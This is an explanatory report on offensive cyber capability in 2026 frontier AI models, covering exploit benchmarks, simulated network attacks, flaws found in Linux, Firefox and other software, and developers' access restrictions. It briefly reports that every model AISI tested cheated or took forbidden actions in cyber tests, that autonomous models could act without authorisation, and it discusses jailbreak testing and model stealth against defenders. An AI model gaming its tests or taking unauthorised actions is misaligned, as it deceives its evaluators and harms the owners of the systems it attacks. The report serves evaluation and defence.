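# Offensive cyber capability in frontier AI models: commercial value, misuse risk and safeguards

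## What offensive cyber capability is, and why defenders want it too

Offensive cyber capability is the ability to find weaknesses in computer systems and use them, without the owner's permission, to read private data, take control of a machine or stop it from working. For decades only a small number of trained people had this ability. In 2026 frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time, gained it too. When the American developer Anthropic announced its model Claude Mythos Preview in April, it wrote in *Project Glasswing* (2026) that AI models could now surpass all but the most skilled humans at finding and exploiting software flaws. Anthropic and its rivals OpenAI and Google sell this ability to organisations that defend software, but withhold its least restricted form from the general public. They do both because defending a system and attacking it require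 much the same work.

### Doors, latches and locksmiths

Suppose a block of flats has a side door whose latch doesn't catch when the door swings shut slowly. The latch is a vulnerability, a flaw that someone could use to make software or a system do what its owner forbids, even if nobody ever does. A tenant who discovers that one firm push opens the door every time has an exploit, a working way to use the vulnerability. While the manufacturer doesn't know about the flaw and no fix exists, it is a zero-day. The new latch that the manufacturer later sends out to fix it is a patch. If the landlord pays a locksmith to try every door in the building, that is a penetration test, an authorised attempt to break into a system to find its weaknesses.

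Researchers may try to break into a server to learn what an attacker could do with a flaw, and malicious attackers can use the same methods, according to Shao (2026) in *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model amid growing alarm*. The difference is whether the server's owner has given permission, which can't be determined from the methods alone.

Unlike a bad door latch, a software flaw may exist in millions of identical copies, and an attacker can exploit it from another continent. *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, gives examples. The WannaCry and NotPetya attacks, among the most damaging of the past decade, exploited such flaws, and in 2021 a single flaw in Log4j, a component of many programs, exposed millions of systems almost at once. A patch protects only those who install it. Specialists call a flaw an "N-day"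 when it is public but many users have yet to patch it.

Such flaws often survive for years. Anthropic says this is because finding and exploiting them took expertise that few people had, and IAPS likewise describes the search as slow, manual and expensive. The scarcity of experts kept software makers from checking everything they shipped, but it also protected them, because most would-be attackers could not find the flaws either. A model that makes this expertise widely available helps software makers find more of the flaws, but it also helps attackers find and exploit them.

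### Four kinds of work

"Hacking" covers several tasks, mainly finding a flaw, proving that someone can exploit it, moving through a network after the first break-in, and fixing the flaw. A model may be good at one of these tasks and poor at another.

Nearly everyone who writes or runs software wants its flaws found. Companies look for flaws in their own products, volunteers look for them in the open-source programs they maintain, whose code anyone may read and reuse, and "bug bounty" hunters report them to software makers for rewards. Attackers look for flaws too, and their requests to an AI model can look the same as a defender's. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) gives the example "find vulnerabilities in my code", which could come from a programmer preparing a patch or from someone planning to break in.

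Defenders have a good reason to want proof that a flaw is usable, because many flaws do little harm. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), a technical post by Anthropic's security researchers, describes one such case, a sixteen-year-old error in a popular video program. The researchers thought it would be hard to build a working exploit from the error and did not rate it as critical. A maintainer with two hundred reports and little time needs to know which of them matter, and a working exploit can show that a flaw is serious. For an attacker, the exploit is itself the goal. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic's greatest concern in internal testing was the model's ability to turn flaws into the building blocks of an exploit and then combine those blocks into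 a complete attack.

Moving through a network matters because the first machine an intruder reaches seldom holds anything valuable. The legitimate customers for this skill are "red teams", professionals who simulate attacks on their own employer or a client to see how far an intruder would get and whether anyone would notice. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, measures this skill separately from solving single puzzles. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports continued improvement on the puzzles and significant improvement on multi-step simulated attacks.

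Fixing the flaw is the only task that attackers have no direct use for. But they can study a published patch to find where the flaw was, then attack systems whose owners have not installed it. Carlini and colleagues found that Mythos Preview could also turn N-days (publicly known flaws) into exploits.

Anthropic's customer categories give some idea of who wants which task. Its *Cyber Verification Program* offers malware analysis and checking of reported flaws to security teams, maintainers and individual researchers. It offers exploit development and penetration testing to specialist firms and in-house red teams, and testing of systems such as power grids and interbank transfers to a small group of organisations with the authority to do it. The company prohibits extortion, mass destruction of data and several other uses for everybody. These prohibitions mostly cover purposes and consequences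 rather than technical skills, and a developer can write such limits into a contract far more easily than it can train them into a model.

### Helping a person and working alone

A model can contribute to any of these tasks in two ways, and the difference affects how much danger it adds. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026), from the Shanghai AI Laboratory, calls them "uplift" and "autonomy". With uplift, the model acts as a person's collaborator, lowering the technical barrier for beginners and making existing attackers more efficient. More exactly, uplift is how much better a person or group performs a task with a model than without it. With autonomy, the model is the main operator and carries out an attack from the first survey of the target to the final objective.

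Uplift and autonomy need different tests. To estimate uplift, Liu and colleagues used capture-the-flag challenges, puzzles in which the player must break into a practice system and retrieve a hidden piece of text. They chose these because each puzzle isolates a skill that a human attacker might lack. To test autonomy, they built 32 practice environments in which a model had to do everything from analysing a flaw to producing a working exploit. On the puzzles, models available by the end of January 2026 solved easy and medium problems quickly, failed those that needed long planning, and tended to get stuck after a first error.

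A new model passed that ceiling within the year. On 1 September, OpenAI concluded in *Path to Astra* (2026) that GPT-6 Astra, given suitable tools and access, could find unknown flaws in many well-defended systems and build exploits for them without a person directing each step. OpenAI had already observed in February that its models had gone from completing a few lines of code to working on complex tasks for hours or even days.

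The model does not work entirely alone, since a person still chooses the target, supplies the tools and starts the run. Carlini and colleagues placed a program and its source code in an isolated environment, gave the model an instruction of about a paragraph, and left it to read the code, test for possible flaws and write a report. But the person who starts the run may need to know very little about security. The same researchers report that Anthropic engineers with no formal security training asked Mythos Preview in the evening to find a serious flaw and had a complete working exploit the next morning. It is hard to say whether that counts as uplift or autonomy, because the engineers could do something that had been out of reach the day before, but the model did nearly all of the work.

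The distinction still matters in practice. If models mainly help people, the number of skilled attackers partly limits the damage, and the main question is whether novices or experts gain more. If models work alone, one person can run many attempts at once, and Liu and colleagues expect attacks at a scale and speed that human teams could not manage. Defenders can benefit too, by setting many copies of a model to work on different parts of a large program. Autonomous models could also cause harm without a malicious user, by taking actions that nobody authorised. OpenAI's account of Astra lists this and malicious use as two routes to severe harm.

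### Why developers cannot simply leave the skill out

Carlini and colleagues at Anthropic write that they did not explicitly train Mythos Preview for offensive cyber skills, which "emerged as a downstream consequence of general improvements in code, reasoning, and autonomy". They add that the improvements that made the model better at patching flaws also made it better at exploiting them.

Finding a vulnerability is much like finding an ordinary bug. A programmer looking for a bug reads the code, guesses where its behavior differs from what its author intended, and runs the program to check. Someone looking for a vulnerability does the same, then asks whether an outsider could cause that behavior on purpose. Companies pay for coding models because they are good at the steps the two tasks share. Goldman (2026) reported in February, in *OpenAI's new model leaps ahead in coding capabilities*,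 that the same abilities that made GPT-5.3-Codex so effective at writing and testing code raised the security concern. OpenAI drew the connection itself two months later in *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026), which calls cyber capabilities "inherently dual-use", meaning useful to both defenders and attackers, and notes that steady gains in coding by autonomous models have direct implications for security.

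Anthropic's statement concerns its own training process, which outsiders cannot inspect, and a company has some interest in presenting a dangerous ability as an accident of general progress. But results from Liu and colleagues, who have no stake in Anthropic's account, support it. They tested models from Chinese and American developers and found a strong correlation between general reasoning ability and success at offensive puzzles. The speed of the change is also consistent with Anthropic's account. In March, Anthropic's researchers judged that an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, was far better at finding and fixing flaws than at exploiting them, with a near-zero success rate at developing exploits unaided. A month later, they described Mythos Preview as being in a different league.

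None of this proves that the skill is impossible to remove, because a correlation across models cannot show what would happen if a developer tried hard to train away one ability and keep the other. Some of the skill also comes from specialised training. Shao reports that OpenAI trains its Cyber models to improve specialised security skills as well as to refuse less, and that, according to the company, GPT-6 Cyber outperforms the general-purpose Astra on most cyber tasks. A developer could skip this training, but that would help less than one might hope, because Astra had reached OpenAI's highest cyber risk level before the specialised version existed.

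In practice, the companies have left the skill in their models and restricted access to it. Anthropic at first deemed models of the Mythos class too dangerous to release, as Nolan (2026) reported in Fortune. In June it released one to the public as Fable 5. Infosecurity Magazine's *New Fable 5 Is a "Mythos-Class" LLM Available to All, Anthropic Announces* describes it as the same underlying model as Mythos 5, but with additional guardrails. Mythos 5 went only to vetted users. When a member of the public asks Fable 5 for certain kinds of security help, another model, Opus 4.8, answers instead, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Releases Mythos-Like Model Without Cyber Capabilities* (2026). That headline is a little misleading, since Fable 5 still has the capabilities but the public is blocked from using them. An Anthropic product manager acknowledged, in Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI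 are now cybersecurity's kingmakers*, that some legitimate security work might get routed away from Fable 5 as well.

Fuzzers, which feed huge quantities of random input to other software and watch for crashes, are an earlier example of a dual-use security tool. Carlini and colleagues recall that people worried fuzzers would help attackers find flaws faster. They did, but today they are a standard part of defence. The researchers expect language models to follow the same course eventually, but concede that attackers could have the advantage in the short term if developers release models carelessly. The precedent is only partly encouraging, because a fuzzer just reports a crash, and a human expert has to work out whether and how it can be exploited. Mythos Preview can often do that part too, so the shortage of experts that slowed the misuse of fuzzers offers less protection this time.

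### The main events of 2026

Most of the evidence comes from nine months in which the two leading American developers repeatedly released stronger models and revised the terms of access to them. "High" and "Critical" in the table are levels in OpenAI's framework for rating dangerous capabilities. OpenAI published its *Safety overview* (2026) with the release of Astra.

| Date | Event | Account |
|---|---|---|
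| 5 February | OpenAI releases GPT-5.3-Codex, its first model rated "High" for cybersecurity, and starts Trusted Access for Cyber, a programme for vetted security professionals | Goldman; OpenAI |
| 7 April | Anthropic announces Claude Mythos Preview and limits it to selected organisations | Anthropic |
| 9 June | Anthropic releases Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to vetted partners | Nolan |
| 3 September | OpenAI releases GPT-6 Astra, its first model rated "Critical" for cybersecurity | OpenAI |
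| 6 October | Anthropic divides its access programme for security professionals into three tiers | Anthropic |
| 5 November | OpenAI introduces GPT-6 Cyber, a specialised model, to a small group of approved customers | Shao |

### What the evidence has to settle

Shao describes security as an important path to business sales for OpenAI, and Axios observes that selective access lets developers earn money from their most powerful models while keeping those models away from criminals. But it is difficult to tell how much demand the cyber capability itself creates, because it is closely tied to coding skill. A bank that buys a frontier model, for example, may want it mostly for writing ordinary software.

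Criminals and hostile states attacked computer systems long before these models existed, so the harm the models add is the difference between the attacks that occur with them and those that would have occurred without them. Sceptics about this added harm have a serious argument, which Epoch AI, a research organisation, took up in June. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on a range of cyber tests, and its launch led to no catastrophe. But the absence of a catastrophe is a weak measure of how much harm the models add.

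Lastly, can safeguards allow useful work and limit harmful work when both may begin with the same request? Refusing every such request would stop penetration testers as well as attackers and destroy much of the product's value to defenders. But if a safeguard accepted any user's claim to be a tester, attackers could get past it by lying.

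## Benchmarks and simulated networks: what controlled tests show

Researchers measure a model's offensive skill by giving it a practice target and a goal, then checking whether it achieves the goal. A benchmark is a fixed set of such tasks, which allows comparison between models. A success rate means little unless the reader knows the goal, which can range from crashing a program to taking over an entire simulated company network. Scores also depend on how much computing power the testers allow and whether they have switched off the developer's safeguards.

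### Puzzles and crashes

The simplest tests are capture-the-flag puzzles like those in Cybench, a public set of 40 that Liu and colleagues used to estimate uplift. AISI writes its own puzzles at several levels of difficulty. In early 2024 models completed just over 10% of its apprentice-level tasks, and by late 2025 they completed about half, according to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*. No model could complete an expert-level task before April 2025. A year later AISI found that Mythos Preview completed expert-level tasks 73% of the time, with up to 50 million tokens per attempt (tokens are the fragments of text a model reads and writes).

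Puzzles no longer separate the best models very well. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the company retired its internal set because recent models had saturated it, scoring too close to the maximum for the test to distinguish them. Puzzle authors also tend to invent the security flaws and plant them in small programs.

CyberGym instead uses 1,507 real flaws from 188 software projects. The model's main task is to write an input that reproduces a known flaw by crashing the program. Lee and Brumley (2026) object in *ExploitBench* that a crash is only an early stage of an attack and that the hard part comes afterwards.

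### From a known flaw to a working exploit

Lee and Brumley designed ExploitBench to measure how far a model can go beyond crashing a program. It contains 41 flaws in V8, the engine that runs the code of web pages in Chrome and several other browsers. Google has already fixed all of them, and the model receives the fix, a short description and the source code, so it doesn't have to find the flaw itself. The benchmark measures progress in 16 steps. The lowest steps require only that the model reach the faulty code and make it misbehave. Higher steps require it to control memory inside the engine's protective barrier, then outside it. The top step is arbitrary code execution, where the model runs code of its own choosing and effectively takes over the program. Software checks every step, in many cases against random values that change each time, so a model cannot pass just by claiming success.

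In the first results, from May 2026, each model had 300 turns per flaw, with each turn consisting of one round of reasoning and one tool use. The eight publicly available models routinely reached the faulty code and triggered crashes, but only GPT-5.5 got past the barrier, and it did so on only one flaw. Mythos Preview, which was not publicly available, achieved code execution on 18 of the 41 flaws. Google offers $10,000 for the first working exploit of each flaw, which gives some idea of how hard they are to exploit.

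*ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) covers a wider range of software. Its 898 tasks come from real flaws in ordinary programs, V8 and the Linux kernel. The model starts with an input that triggers the flaw, and it succeeds only if it runs unauthorised code and uses that code to retrieve a secret. A second AI system reads the record of the attempt to check that the model used the intended flaw and not an easier one. Academic researchers designed the benchmark, but employees of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google are among the co-authors and helped with some of the experiments.

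With two hours per task, Mythos Preview solved 157 tasks (about 17%), GPT-5.5 solved 120 (about 13%), GPT-5.4 solved 54 and Claude Opus 4.6 solved 15. For these runs, the testers had switched off both the developers' safeguards and the standard defences that make real programs harder to exploit. With the defences on, Wang and colleagues found that success fell substantially, but not to zero.

GPT-6 Astra raised the scores again in September. The figures below are OpenAI's own, from the system card and the launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*. They compare Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol, the company's previous leading model for cyber work.

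| Test | What the model must do | Astra | Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench | Climb the 16 steps for each of 41 older V8 flaws | 100% | 78.5% |
| ExploitBench (June–August 2026) | Exploit 20 recent V8 flaws | 39.0% | 5.5% |
| ExploitGym | Achieve code execution, with no credit for partial progress | 42.4% | 30.3% |
| SEC-bench Pro | Find and trigger flaws in two browser engines | 85.4% | 79.1% |
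| SRE-Bench | Work out how a program functions without its source code | 88.0% | 55.9% |
| Sandbox Bench | Find and exploit flaws in software resembling parts of OpenAI's systems | 10 of 22 | 1 of 22 |

Astra's 100% score means that it achieved code execution at least once in the five attempts OpenAI gave it at each of the 41 flaws. OpenAI reports that in one case Astra failed to build an exploit from the flaw it was given, then recalled a different published flaw and broke in through that one. OpenAI believes that contamination, the presence of test material or something close to it in a model's training data, may have inflated the score.

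The company therefore built a second version of the test from 20 serious V8 flaws that became public after Astra's training data ended. Astra scored 39.0%, down from 100% on the first version, but memory may not explain the whole drop. The newer flaws may be harder, and OpenAI describes the newer results by how often the models achieved code execution, which is a stricter measure than the best of five attempts with credit for partial steps. Sol fell from 78.5% to 5.5%, so the gap between the two models was wider on the recent flaws. Astra also found two previously unknown flaws during the test and used them in its exploits. OpenAI says these results show what Astra can do for users of Daybreak Blue, a restricted form of access for defensive work, not what the default version does.

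Contamination is unlikely to explain the SRE-Bench result, because the benchmark's 19 underlying programs were developed privately. Astra solved 99.2% of the tasks when given four attempts at each instead of one.

Astra's 42.4% on ExploitGym is not directly comparable with the 17% that Wang and colleagues recorded for Mythos Preview, because OpenAI ran a revised version with 869 tasks and replaced the time limit with a token limit. OpenAI also lists Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 at 30.4%, level with Sol. Astra got full marks on ExploitBench but failed more than half of the ExploitGym tasks, so "can exploit known flaws" is too broad a description of either result.

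### Attacks on a whole network

V8 is a single component, and an intruder usually has to get through many. A cyber range, a simulated network for practising or testing attacks and defences, is closer to a real intrusion. AISI's range The Last Ones imitates a corporate network. The model starts with a foothold inside the network, and the attack takes 32 steps, from the first survey to control of the whole network. AISI estimates that a person would need 20 hours to complete it.

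In April 2026 Mythos Preview became the first model to finish the range, in 3 of 10 attempts. It averaged 22 steps across all ten, and the next best model, Opus 4.6, averaged 16. AISI allowed up to 100 million tokens per attempt. Mythos Preview could not finish a second range, Cooling Tower, which simulates an attack on an industrial control system. It got stuck among the range's ordinary office computers, so AISI drew no firm conclusion about its skill with industrial equipment.

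The next month, AISI tested a newer version of the same model. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that the newer version finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10, while GPT-5.5 finished The Last Ones in 3 of 10. Three successes in ten attempts are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%, so some of the apparent improvement on The Last Ones could be luck. Luck is less likely to explain all of the improvement, because the newer version also achieved the first completions of Cooling Tower.

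The testers' budget also affects these results. AISI's *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* reports tests of seven models, released between August 2024 and February 2026, with different amounts of computing. Progress rose "log-linearly", meaning that each doubling of computing added roughly the same number of steps, and the researchers saw no levelling off. A model that fails with one budget may therefore succeed with a larger one. The budgets are not large by the standards of organised crime. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) cites a March estimate by the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) that a full attempt at a simulated corporate attack cost about £65.

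Liu and colleagues tested autonomy with PACEbench, whose environments cover four kinds of scenario instead of one long attack. They argue that a test of autonomy should also examine how a model adapts to defensive countermeasures, which AISI's ranges do not contain.

### How fast the scores are rising

AISI expresses the trend as a "time horizon", the time a human expert would need for the longest tasks that a model can complete with a given reliability. It estimates that Claude Sonnet 4.5 would succeed 80% of the time at tasks that take an expert 16 minutes. If the horizon doubles every *d* months, it grows by a factor of 2^(12/*d*) in a year.

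In November 2025, AISI estimated the horizon's doubling time, *d*, at 8 months, which implies about 2.8-fold growth in a year. By February 2026 it had revised this to 4.7 months, which implies almost sixfold growth. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then performed well above both trends, and AISI says it is unclear whether they mark a new, faster trend or an isolated jump.

The estimate is fairly insensitive to the choice of models, since the figure for the period before Mythos Preview stays between 4.1 and 5.0 months when any one of them is left out. The tasks are a bigger weakness. Only six would take an expert eight hours or more, and the longest takes twelve. Mythos Preview completed all six every time, so the test can no longer measure the limit of that model's ability. AISI timed experts on just over a third of its tasks and relied on estimates for the rest. It also limits every model to 2.5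 million tokens per task to keep results comparable over the years, which understates what recent models can do.

Separate measurements give similar rates. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports that Lyptus Research, an AI safety firm, tested ten security professionals and found a doubling time of 5.7 months since 2024, compared with 9.8 months since 2019. For software engineering in general, AISI derives a doubling time of 4.2 months from data from METR, a research non-profit.

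The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, says that recent models are in line with long-term trends and that there has been no sudden jump. It cites a largely accurate forecast from early 2025 that scores on a leading coding benchmark would rise from roughly 60% to 87% within about a year. That is good evidence about coding, but it doesn't settle whether progress in cyber skill has sped up since. The two views also differ less in practice than they seem to, because even at the slower of AISI's two rates, a one-hour horizon would grow to eight hours in two years.

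### Kimi K3 and the gap to closed models

A developer can restrict or withdraw a closed model, but it cannot control an open-weight model after release, because anyone can download the parameters and run them. Open-weight models' scores therefore matter even when they trail those of closed models. In July 2026 AISI found that two recent open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released 4 to 7 months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap had been 6 to 10 months.

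The Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 that same month. AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested the model before the planned release of its parameters and published the results on 23 July in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). Kimi K3 scored 32% on ExploitBench, ahead of GLM-5.2 at 24%. It earned that score entirely from partial steps and achieved code execution on none of the 41 flaws, while the most capable closed models averaged 20. On The Last Ones, it reached step 17 on average, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the leading American models. It finished the attack once in ten attempts, while the strongest closed models finished six or seven times.

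For this comparison, the testers disabled the closed models' safeguards to measure the models' maximum capability. The public versions have those safeguards switched on. Kimi K3's own safeguards did not stop it from attempting to develop exploits or attack the simulated network. The scores may therefore overstate the difference in usable skill for someone without special access to the closed models.

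The size of the gap is also uncertain. UK AISI and CAISI combine results from many tests into one overall cyber rating per model, but Kimi K3's rating has a wide margin of error because it rests on ExploitBench alone. The way the model was hosted limited what they could run. Kimi K3 might still be able to reach code execution, despite doing so on none of the 41 flaws. If the flaws are treated as a random sample, a model that succeeds 7% of the time would have about a one-in-twenty chance of scoring zero.

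### How much of a score belongs to the model

Riegler, Schwall and colleagues (2026) argue in *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* that current tests overstate harm and count work done by the scaffold as the model's own. A scaffold is software that gives a model tools, memory and a procedure to follow.

The researchers' evidence on harm comes from jailbreaks, which are attempts to get a model to do what its developer trained it to refuse. They tried 225 on each of two older models, on topics that included explosives and hacking. An automated judge counted 40% of those against Claude Sonnet 4 as successful. One of the researchers then read the responses that the judge had passed and found no usable harmful content in any of them. Often the judge had mistaken a neatly structured refusal for compliance. The judge was less misleading on GPT-4o, where it counted 60.9% as successful and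 the researcher counted 45.8%. That researcher made these decisions alone and did not record them individually. Two other automated graders put Claude's rate at 5% and 12% instead of zero, though they agreed that GPT-4o did much worse.

This is a real problem for tests of safeguards, but less so for the main cyber benchmarks, which usually verify success mechanically. In ExploitBench, software checks each step, so no judge can mistake a polite refusal for code execution. ExploitGym does use an AI judge, but only to decide whether to reject attempts that have already retrieved the secret.

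The argument that results depend on the scaffold, the software around the model, is harder to dismiss. Riegler and colleagues tested a model with 1.2 billion parameters, compared with Kimi K3's 2.8 trillion, in a pipeline with handcrafted parts that included pattern-matching rules and a ready-made collection of exploits. The pipeline found all nine flaws planted in a program. Without the handcrafted parts, the same model found none that were confirmed by a crash, or two if naming the right line of code counts as a find. The first result alone would have given a greatly inflated view of the model's ability. The researchers also cite other work in which changing only the scaffold moved one model's score on a general computing benchmark between 20% and 80%.

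But the experiment involved a single target and a very weak model, so it shows only that a scaffold can account for nearly all of a system's success, not that it does so in tests of frontier models. Lee and Brumley gave every model the same six simple tools and no exploit collection. Mythos Preview took over V8 through 18 flaws and the public models through none, a difference that the tools cannot explain because every model had the same ones. When Lee and Brumley instead ran each model in its developer's own software, GPT-5.5 gained code execution on one flaw where it had previously fallen just short. The scaffold's effect there was small compared with the difference between models. AISI also uses a simple scaffold for its time-horizon estimates.

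Work on real systems also addresses the concern that flaws were planted to suit a particular pipeline. The security firm Irregular tested Astra on 226 challenges involving current software and hardware, with no prepared route to success. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that Astra solved 86 and Sol 34. AISI staff spent two weeks using frontier models to look for faults in a copy of the institute's research platform, a defended cloud system. AISI says they found several, including one that would have let an attacker impersonate other users. People guided that search, so it is better evidence that the models are useful than that they can work autonomously.

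Riegler and colleagues describe restricting frontier models as necessary but insufficient. If a good scaffold can improve a weak model as much as they found, a test with plain tools may understate what a skilled attacker could do with a freely available model.

Cheating is another reason to check how a model achieved its score. All five OpenAI and Anthropic models that AISI examined took shortcuts or forbidden actions in its cyber tests, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*.

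### Defenders, alarms and stealth

Unlike many real networks, The Last Ones has no people or software watching for intruders, so a model is not penalized for actions that would otherwise set off an alarm. Its designers also built in a route to the goal. For these reasons, AISI concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company networks once someone had given it access, and would not say whether it could attack well-defended ones.

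Stealth matters because an intruder whom defenders notice partway through an attack may lose access before doing much damage. Models do less well on the few measurements of stealth than on those of other skills. Woodward and Rogoyski report that in March the NCSC found the activity of the models then available noisy and fairly easy to detect. On Irregular's short evasion tasks, Astra succeeded 52% of the time and Sol 51%, whereas average success at finding and exploiting flaws rose from 85% with Sol to 100% with Astra. A success rate of about half is still substantial, and attackers have little need for stealth against targets that nobody monitors.

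In Irregular's tests, too, no attack on a fully hardened target succeeded, and neither model solved any challenge in the hardest category. However, OpenAI's own experts reported working exploits against a hardened browser and operating system after letting Astra run for many hours with up to 64 subagents. The two organisations may define "hardened" differently.

AISI is now building ranges with active monitoring and real-time incident response. It expects that undefended ranges will soon be too easy to reveal differences between the most capable models.

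## Flaws found in real software

AI companies have published many counts of the flaws their models have found in real software. Some counts include everything a model has flagged as suspicious, while others include only flaws that a software maker has confirmed or fixed. The first kind of count can be more than ten times as large as the second.

### Old flaws in well-checked code

Models could find unknown flaws in important software before Mythos Preview existed. In 2025, *How I used o3 to find CVE-2025-37899* described how Heelan used o3, a general-purpose OpenAI model, to find one in the Linux kernel, the core software of most of the world's servers. Heelan thought such models would make experts much more productive but would not replace them soon. By March 2026, Anthropic had counted more than 500 zero-days that Claude had found in well-tested open-source programs. *Claude Code Found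 a Linux Vulnerability Hidden for 23 Years* recounts how Anthropic's Nicholas Carlini used the company's coding tool to find several Linux flaws that an attacker could exploit over a network. He told a conference that he had never found one before.

When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April, it reported that the model had found thousands of zero-days, including some in every major operating system and web browser, and gave three examples. A 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, let anyone who could connect to a machine crash it. The second example was the 16-year-old video flaw that Carlini and colleagues did not rate as critical. It was in FFmpeg, in a line of code that automated testing tools had run five million times without catching the error. In the Linux kernel, the model combined several flaws to turn an ordinary user's access into complete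 control of the machine.

Maintainers had fixed all of these flaws before Anthropic described them, so other researchers could check the details. For many of the unfixed flaws, Anthropic published a cryptographic hash of a document, which identifies the document without revealing its contents. Once Anthropic releases the document, anyone can confirm that the company had it in April, but no one can tell from the hash whether the flaw is serious.

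### Firefox, searched three times

Several models have searched Mozilla's Firefox browser for flaws within a year. In early 2026 Claude Opus 4.6 found 22 flaws in two weeks. Mozilla rated 14 of them as high severity, which Anthropic says is almost a fifth of the number of high-severity flaws Mozilla fixed in all of 2025. Mozilla then found and fixed 271 flaws in Firefox 150 while testing Mythos Preview. This is one of the more reliable counts because it covers flaws that Mozilla itself thought worth fixing.

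It is less reliable as a comparison of the two models, since Mozilla may have searched more code, or searched it for longer, the second time. Anthropic ran a closer comparison with Firefox flaws that Mozilla had already patched. Opus 4.6 produced a working exploit twice in several hundred attempts, and Mythos Preview did so 181 times. (These are successful attempts, not 181 different flaws.)

In November, OpenAI announced that GPT-6 Cyber had found another 81 unknown flaws in Firefox, all of which Mozilla classified as high severity. The model also showed that 30 known issues were worse than people had thought, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Approved Defenders and Rates It Critical* (2026). EconoTimes' *GPT-6 Cyber Identified 81 Previously Unknown Firefox Vulnerabilities, OpenAI Says* (2026) reports that OpenAI suggested fixes and Mozilla began distributing updates.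 Some of the 81 may be in code that Mozilla had added since the spring, but the earlier search, which led to 271 fixes, still left flaws in the browser.

### Ten thousand flaws at Glasswing's partners

Project Glasswing is Anthropic's programme for giving Mythos Preview to organisations that maintain critical software. In its first weeks, about 50 partners found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity in their own software. Anthropic repeated this total in June in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). The partners counted the flaws themselves, and nobody has published a list. Anthropic says that publishing details before the fixes are widely installed would endanger users.

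Some outside evidence suggests that the partners are finding many more flaws than before, though it doesn't confirm the total of 10,000. The web infrastructure company Cloudflare reported 2,000 bugs, including 400 of high or critical severity, with fewer false alarms than its team expects from human testers. A release from the security company Palo Alto Networks contained over five times the usual number of patches, and Microsoft told customers to expect larger batches of patches for some time.

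### 948 ways to take over a Linux machine

OpenAI has published the largest count of flaws found in a single program. OpenAI's *A thousand fewer paths to root*, published on 4 November, describes AI agents that searched the Linux kernel for flaws, tried to exploit them and wrote proposed patches. ("Root" is the account with complete control of a Linux machine.) The agents started with 2,308 possible flaws and reproduced 1,724 of them, according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI generates 948 root exploits on Linux for US$ 1.2 million* (2026). They built 1,169 working exploits, which covered 948 distinct flaws once OpenAI removed variants of the same problem. The agents ran the exploits on a standard version of Linux with its usual protections switched on. Kovacs (2026), in *AI Agents Got Root on Linux via 948 Kernel Flaws*, puts the cost at roughly $1,280 per flaw.

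A working exploit is strong evidence that a flaw is real. But all 948 require the attacker to already have an ordinary user's access to the machine, so they would help an intruder who has broken in, but not someone trying to break in over the internet.

Shao reports that 588 of the 948 flaws were previously unknown, so somebody already knew about the other 360. When the ten-day run ended, Linux developers had fixed 61 of the 948 and were publicly discussing 299, a total that is also 360. Developers had probably found these flaws on their own, in which case the 61 fixes are weak evidence of how quickly they respond to OpenAI's reports. The overlap also suggests that different searchers often find the same flaws, and some of those searchers may be attackers.

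OpenAI's earlier counts were smaller. *Tracking down security vulnerabilities* lists 24 Linux flaws of the same type from the middle of the year, 34 flaws in the FreeBSD operating system and one 23-year-old flaw in OpenBSD. The Hacker News (2026) reports that GPT-5.6-Cyber, an earlier specialised model, found a serious flaw in Chrome's V8 engine that Google patched in mid-July.

### A signature scheme and classified networks

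Models have found weaknesses in mathematical designs as well as in code. HAWK was a candidate US standard for digital signatures, which prove who sent a message, and was designed to withstand attack by quantum computers. It had survived two years of expert review. In July 2026 Mythos Preview, working with one researcher, found an attack that effectively halves the strength of HAWK's keys, as Anthropic reported in *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude*. The work took 60 hours, and usage cost about $100,000.

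HAWK's designers withdrew it the next day, according to PostQuantum.com. They could act that quickly because nobody was using the scheme yet. If the attack had become known after governments and companies adopted HAWK, replacing it could have taken years.

Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic's Mythos found flaws in classified US systems during a government test*, reports that Mythos found flaws within hours in an authorised test that American intelligence agencies ran on their own classified networks. The only source, an unnamed official who spoke to the Associated Press, did not say that the model exploited any of them. The report doesn't give the number or severity of the flaws, so it adds little to the better-documented cases.

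### From a finding to an installed fix

Mythos Preview found a flaw in wolfSSL, a cryptography library used in billions of devices. The flaw would have let a criminal run a fake bank website that looked perfectly genuine to visitors. After a finding like this, one of six outside security firms or Anthropic's own staff reproduce the flaw, reassess its severity and check whether a fix already exists. They then write a detailed report for the maintainers, who design a patch.

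The maintainers of wolfSSL have released a patch. Companies that use the library must then add the patch to their products, and the owners of those products must install the update. Anthropic's public counts track flaws only until maintainers publish a fix, so they do not measure how many people the fix protects.

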